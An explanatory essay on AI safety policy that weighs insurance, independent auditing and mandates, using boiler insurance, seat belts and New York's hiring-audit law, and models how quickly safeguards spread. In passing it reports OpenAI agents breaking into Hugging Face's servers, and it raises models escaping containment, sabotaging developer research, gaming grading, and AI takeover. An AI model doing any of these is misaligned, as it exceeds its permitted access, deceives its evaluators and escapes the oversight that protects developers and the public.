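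Some safeguards would reduce both ordinary insurance claims and the risk of catastrophe. Better containment might have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, an accident that insurers could cover, and it would also help if a much more capable model tried to escape. This overlap is the best argument that insurance would help with catastrophes, but it doesn't extend to every safeguard. For example, testing whether a model could help design a new virus might do almost nothing to reduce ordinary claims.

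### Other ways to pay and choose

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for clients' contracts may become rubber stamps, consciously or not. They list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, regulators, business customers in high-risk fields and an industry-wide levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they don't recommend a model yet because there is little evidence on which works best. Ball and Weil are among the paper's many authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it.

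A levy could raise a useful amount at little cost to each company. If the leading developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, enough for a hundred $1 million audits. Anthropic's proposal for federal regulation includes government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer.

Pooling the money isn't enough if developers still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors would get more work. Someone else would have to assign the auditors. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned environmental auditors to factories, paid them from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully than those whom factories chose and paid, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment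 changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI systems at specialist organisations and government institutes. SecureBio has expertise in biological risks and Apollo in deception, so a random draw could send the wrong experts. An administrator could instead choose from the organisations qualified for each job and rotate them every few years. Developers would worry about showing secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen, and would probably want the right to object to one with ties to a competitor.

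Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", regardless of who pays. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The new body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could repeat part of an audit and compare the results, which would make it more likely to catch a pass given in error.

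Under AB 1405, California can investigate a registered auditor after somebody reports misconduct and can remove the auditor from the register, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections. A developer that received an easy audit has no reason to report it, and outsiders may never see the evidence. The auditor's own employees are the most likely to come forward, and the law protects them from retaliation.

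## How quickly safety spread elsewhere: boilers, seat belts and hiring audits

California's register of AI auditors starts in 2029, and even then no company will have to hire one. How much such delays matter depends on how fast companies adopt safeguards when the law doesn't require them, and how much a legal requirement speeds adoption. The histories of boilers, seat belts and hiring audits give some idea. Insurers inspected American steam boilers for about forty years before states began to write detailed rules for building them. American carmakers had sold seat belts for more than three decades before most people wore them. New York City ordered audits of hiring software in 2021, and very few have appeared.

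### Forty years of boiler insurance

After a disastrous boiler explosion in 1854, engineers and mill owners met in Manchester and set up an association that inspected boilers but did not pay for explosion damage. The first company to offer insurance along with inspections opened in 1859, according to Fitch's insurance paper *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, from about 1916. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now HSB, brought the idea to the United States in 1866.

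In Hartford's early days, a factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40 a year. By Fitch's time, about half of all premium income went on inspection. Inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects between 1906 and 1915, about 184,000 of them dangerous. Fitch reports that inspection lowered insurers' losses as a share of premiums, and that an insurer that skimped on it risked a much larger rise in claims.

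The insurers' inspections could also be better than the government's. Some states and cities required a yearly check, but only a hydraulic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure. Insurers had good reason to look inside the boiler, because they would have to pay if it exploded. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* describes an inspector who examined the inside of a boiler and knocked a hole through the plate with a hammer. Many similar cases came from places where the inspection laws were in full force.

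Hartford also wrote design rules. The National Board, an organisation of boiler inspectors, dates these "Hartford Standards" to 1888 and says a manufacturers' association adopted them the next year. That was fast, but Hartford had already been in business for 22 years when the rules appeared.

Boilers still exploded. Hartford's records for 1880 show 170 explosions, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives 159 for that year and more than 2,000 for the society's first decade. By 1890 the country had about 100,000 boilers, many more than a decade earlier, and typical pressures had risen to 80 pounds per square inch from 30 in 1850. Individual boilers may therefore have become safer while total explosions rose.

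Insurance could do little about owners who didn't buy it, but a federal rule reached some of them. After half a century of boiler insurance, railways still mostly left their locomotive boilers uninsured, and Fitch describes the losses from these as "excessively heavy". The Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, then began requiring railways to get its approval for how they designed, built and inspected locomotive boilers. When Fitch wrote a few years later, statistics for the latest year or two showed noticeably fewer explosions, though that is a short record to judge by.

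Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called for a law on systematic inspection in 1869. Detailed rules came only after a much-publicised disaster in March 1905, when a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A five-person board then drafted rules on pressure limits, plugs and rivets, and the state's legislature endorsed them. Ohio passed a boiler law in 1911, a year after an explosion at a tin-plate works in Canton killed at least 15 people, according to Farm Collector. ASME published its national code in 1915, and states adopted it at different times.

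Some manufacturers fought the code because it limited steam pressure, and one Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The drafting committee included an insurance engineer and could draw on what insurers had learned over decades about which faults made boilers explode. Private inspection probably made a good law easier to write, though it didn't replace the law.

AI insurers and auditors would have to learn faster than boiler insurers did. A boiler corrodes slowly, so a yearly inspection can catch most problems, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

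### Seat belts that nobody fastened

The American carmaker Nash offered seat belts in 1949, and Ford followed in 1955. Only about 2% to one in seven buyers of 1956 Fords ordered them, depending on the account, even though belts should have been easier to sell than boiler inspections because they usually protect the person who buys them. Several states began to require belts in front seats in the early 1960s, and a federal rule required them in all new cars from 1968.

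That rule put seat belts in cars, but most people didn't wear them. The usage rates in the table come from surveys by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

| Year | Position in the United States | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Belts are an optional extra on new Fords | About 2% to 14% of buyers order them |
| 1968 | Federal rule on fitting takes effect | All new cars have them |
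| 1983 | No state makes adults wear them | 14% of people wear them |
| 1987 | Many states have wearing laws | 42% |
| 2004 | Every state except New Hampshire has one | 80% |
| 2024 | Still every state except New Hampshire | 91% |

A company can likewise install a safety monitor and never read its scores. That company would count as a success under a law that requires only installation.

The government tried to use engineering to make people wear seat belts. Most new cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated this, and Congress banned the requirement within about a year.

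Insurers helped bring about the laws requiring people to wear seat belts, though not through premiums. When the Reagan administration scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic belts, the insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified its decision. The government brought the rule back in 1984 but offered to drop it if states with two-thirds of the population passed wearing laws. Carmakers had shown little interest in making people wear belts, but they then lobbied for those laws to avoid the cost of airbags. New York's law, the first, took effect in December 1984.

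Britain moved much faster. It had required belts in new cars since the 1960s, but only about 40% of people in front seats wore them before a law requiring it took effect in January 1983. Within months, more than 90% did. The law had three advantages that AI safeguards don't have yet: the belts were already in the cars, everyone knew how to use them, and police officers could see through the windscreen who wasn't wearing one.

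In the United States in 1983, six people in seven didn't wear a seat belt, even though it was already paid for, took seconds to fasten and could save their own lives. That is discouraging for anyone who expects market demand alone to spread AI safeguards, because a safeguard that costs money and mostly protects strangers is harder to sell.

### A legal duty and 18 audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for racial and gender bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

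The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In federal discrimination cases, a common rule of thumb is that a ratio below 0.8 warrants investigation.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these audits in the autumn of 2023. They checked 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

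The share of employers that broke the law may be lower than 95%, because some don't use such software and others may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. The larger problem is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Two companies could use the same software, and one could escape the law by saying that its managers treat the score as one factor among many. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

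Publishing an audit can also be riskier than hiding it. Local Law 144 allows an employer to keep using software with an impact ratio of 0.6, as long as it publishes the figure. A rejected candidate's lawyer could then use the figure in a discrimination case under other laws. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year. If a company thought it had a one in 20 chance of paying that, hiding a bad result would have an expected cost of about $27,000, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

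The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The law therefore created some business for auditors, but the public saw mostly the favorable results.

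Enforcement gave employers little reason to worry. The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

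All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the check missed those that had published nothing. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, saying that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. A candidate can hardly complain about software that the employer never mentioned, so an employer that posts a flawed audit may still run a greater risk than one that posts nothing.

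This could change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a new data-analysis division. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, which may lead some of them to hire an auditor five years after the city passed the law.

Later laws can avoid some of these faults. Illinois's SB 315, for example, would apply to developers above a revenue threshold, which they couldn't escape by describing their managers' habits differently. Outsiders would also know which companies owed them an audit summary.

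### From 5% of firms to 80%

Suppose 5% of companies use a safeguard, and a government wants to know when 80% will. A common model of how technologies spread assumes that the odds of adoption grow at a steady rate. The odds are the number of companies that have adopted the safeguard divided by the number that haven't, or p/(1 − p) if p is the share of adopters. The model uses the odds because the share itself would soon pass 100% if it kept doubling.

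At 5%, the odds are 5/95, or 1 to 19. At 80% they are 80/20, or 4 to 1. The odds therefore have to grow by a factor of 4 × 19, or 76. Doubling six times multiplies them by 64, and getting to 76 takes about 6.25 doublings. If each doubling takes time T, the wait is

t = T × log₂(76) ≈ 6.25T

Seat belt use in the United States gives a real-world value for T. Between 1983 and 2004, the share of people wearing seat belts rose from 14% to 80%. The odds of wearing one doubled about 4.6 times in those 21 years, or about once every four and a half years. The table compares that rate with two faster ones.

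| Time for the odds to double | Adoption after three years, starting from 5% | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 years (American seat belts) | 8% | 28 years |
| One year | 30% | About six years |
| Three months | More than 99% | About 19 months |

The seat-belt rate already includes the effect of wearing laws. Britain's law produced nearly four doublings within months, so a mandate that people can easily follow and police can enforce doesn't have to take effect gradually. The model also assumes that nothing disrupts the spread. An accident like the one at Brockton might speed it up, and a group of companies that never buys would stop it short of 80%.

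Software can spread much faster than boilers or cars. A developer that builds a probe into its model can protect millions of users in a day, and companies that buy agents from that developer get the safeguard without having to choose it. A doubling time of three months is plausible for such a safeguard, but much less plausible for one that each company has to choose, pay for and fit into its own procedures.

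### How fast the models are changing

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* recorded a new high of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take about four months.

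If the trend continued, the best score would rise by about 22 points in 19 months and by nearly 88 in the six and a quarter years that yearly doubling requires. Boiler inspectors had forty years to adjust as typical pressures rose from 30 pounds to 80. If a safeguard took six years to spread, it would have to work on models far more capable than any its designers had tested, or they would have to keep rebuilding it while they looked for customers. Benchmark points don't measure danger directly, and nobody can project the trend six years ahead with confidence. But METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed suggests that the older trend may be too slow.

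The leading companies' AI capabilities also spread quickly. Sebastian Raschka (2026), an AI researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model and remove its safeguards. If only the leading companies block requests for help with cyberattacks, an attacker may need to wait only about three months for a comparable model without those safeguards.

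Even at the fastest rate in the table, adoption would rise only from 5% to just under 10% in three months. Raschka's estimate is based on general benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, which would allow about two doublings and take adoption to roughly 17%.

A leader's safeguards are still worth having because they protect its own customers and delay misuse, which gives defenders time to repair software with the help of the better model. They matter even more for dangers inside the company, such as a model that sabotages its developer's research, because the most capable models appear there first. But limiting misuse for longer than a few months also requires safeguards outside the model. For example, a bank can require a second approval for large transfers, which protects it whichever model a thief uses.

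### Three years, or longer

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

If Christiano is right, a safeguard that starts at 5% of companies and doubles its odds of adoption every year will reach only about 30% in time. Even 80% might not be enough. Most travellers are better off when four out of five travel agencies have safe chatbots, but a takeover could begin at a single leading developer that left a safeguard out. Customers also have little reason to pay that developer to prevent a disaster that would fall on everyone.

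Laws would also have to move unusually fast. Hashim and colleagues report that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, would not begin until 18 months after it passed. That is half of Christiano's three years, and Europe has already postponed its main high-risk obligations by 16 months because the standards were late. On this view, the most useful steps are those that a few developers can take immediately, under direct government pressure if necessary, while legislators work on the rest.

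In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

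Their argument implies that the market has more time when the danger begins only once a customer uses the AI. A hospital that takes five years to let an AI system change prescriptions can use that time to find a good monitor, while its insurer learns from smaller mistakes. Caution that slows AI purchases can also create demand for evidence that the AI works.

Slow adoption gives society much less time to prepare for harms that don't depend on organisations adopting AI. Hugging Face did not install the OpenAI agents that broke into its servers, and a criminal can download a model and use it without going through a purchasing process. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform rather than leaving safety to the market, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Much of the work on resilience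 has no obvious customer, because a town's quick recovery from a cyberattack on its water supply benefits all its residents, whether or not they paid.
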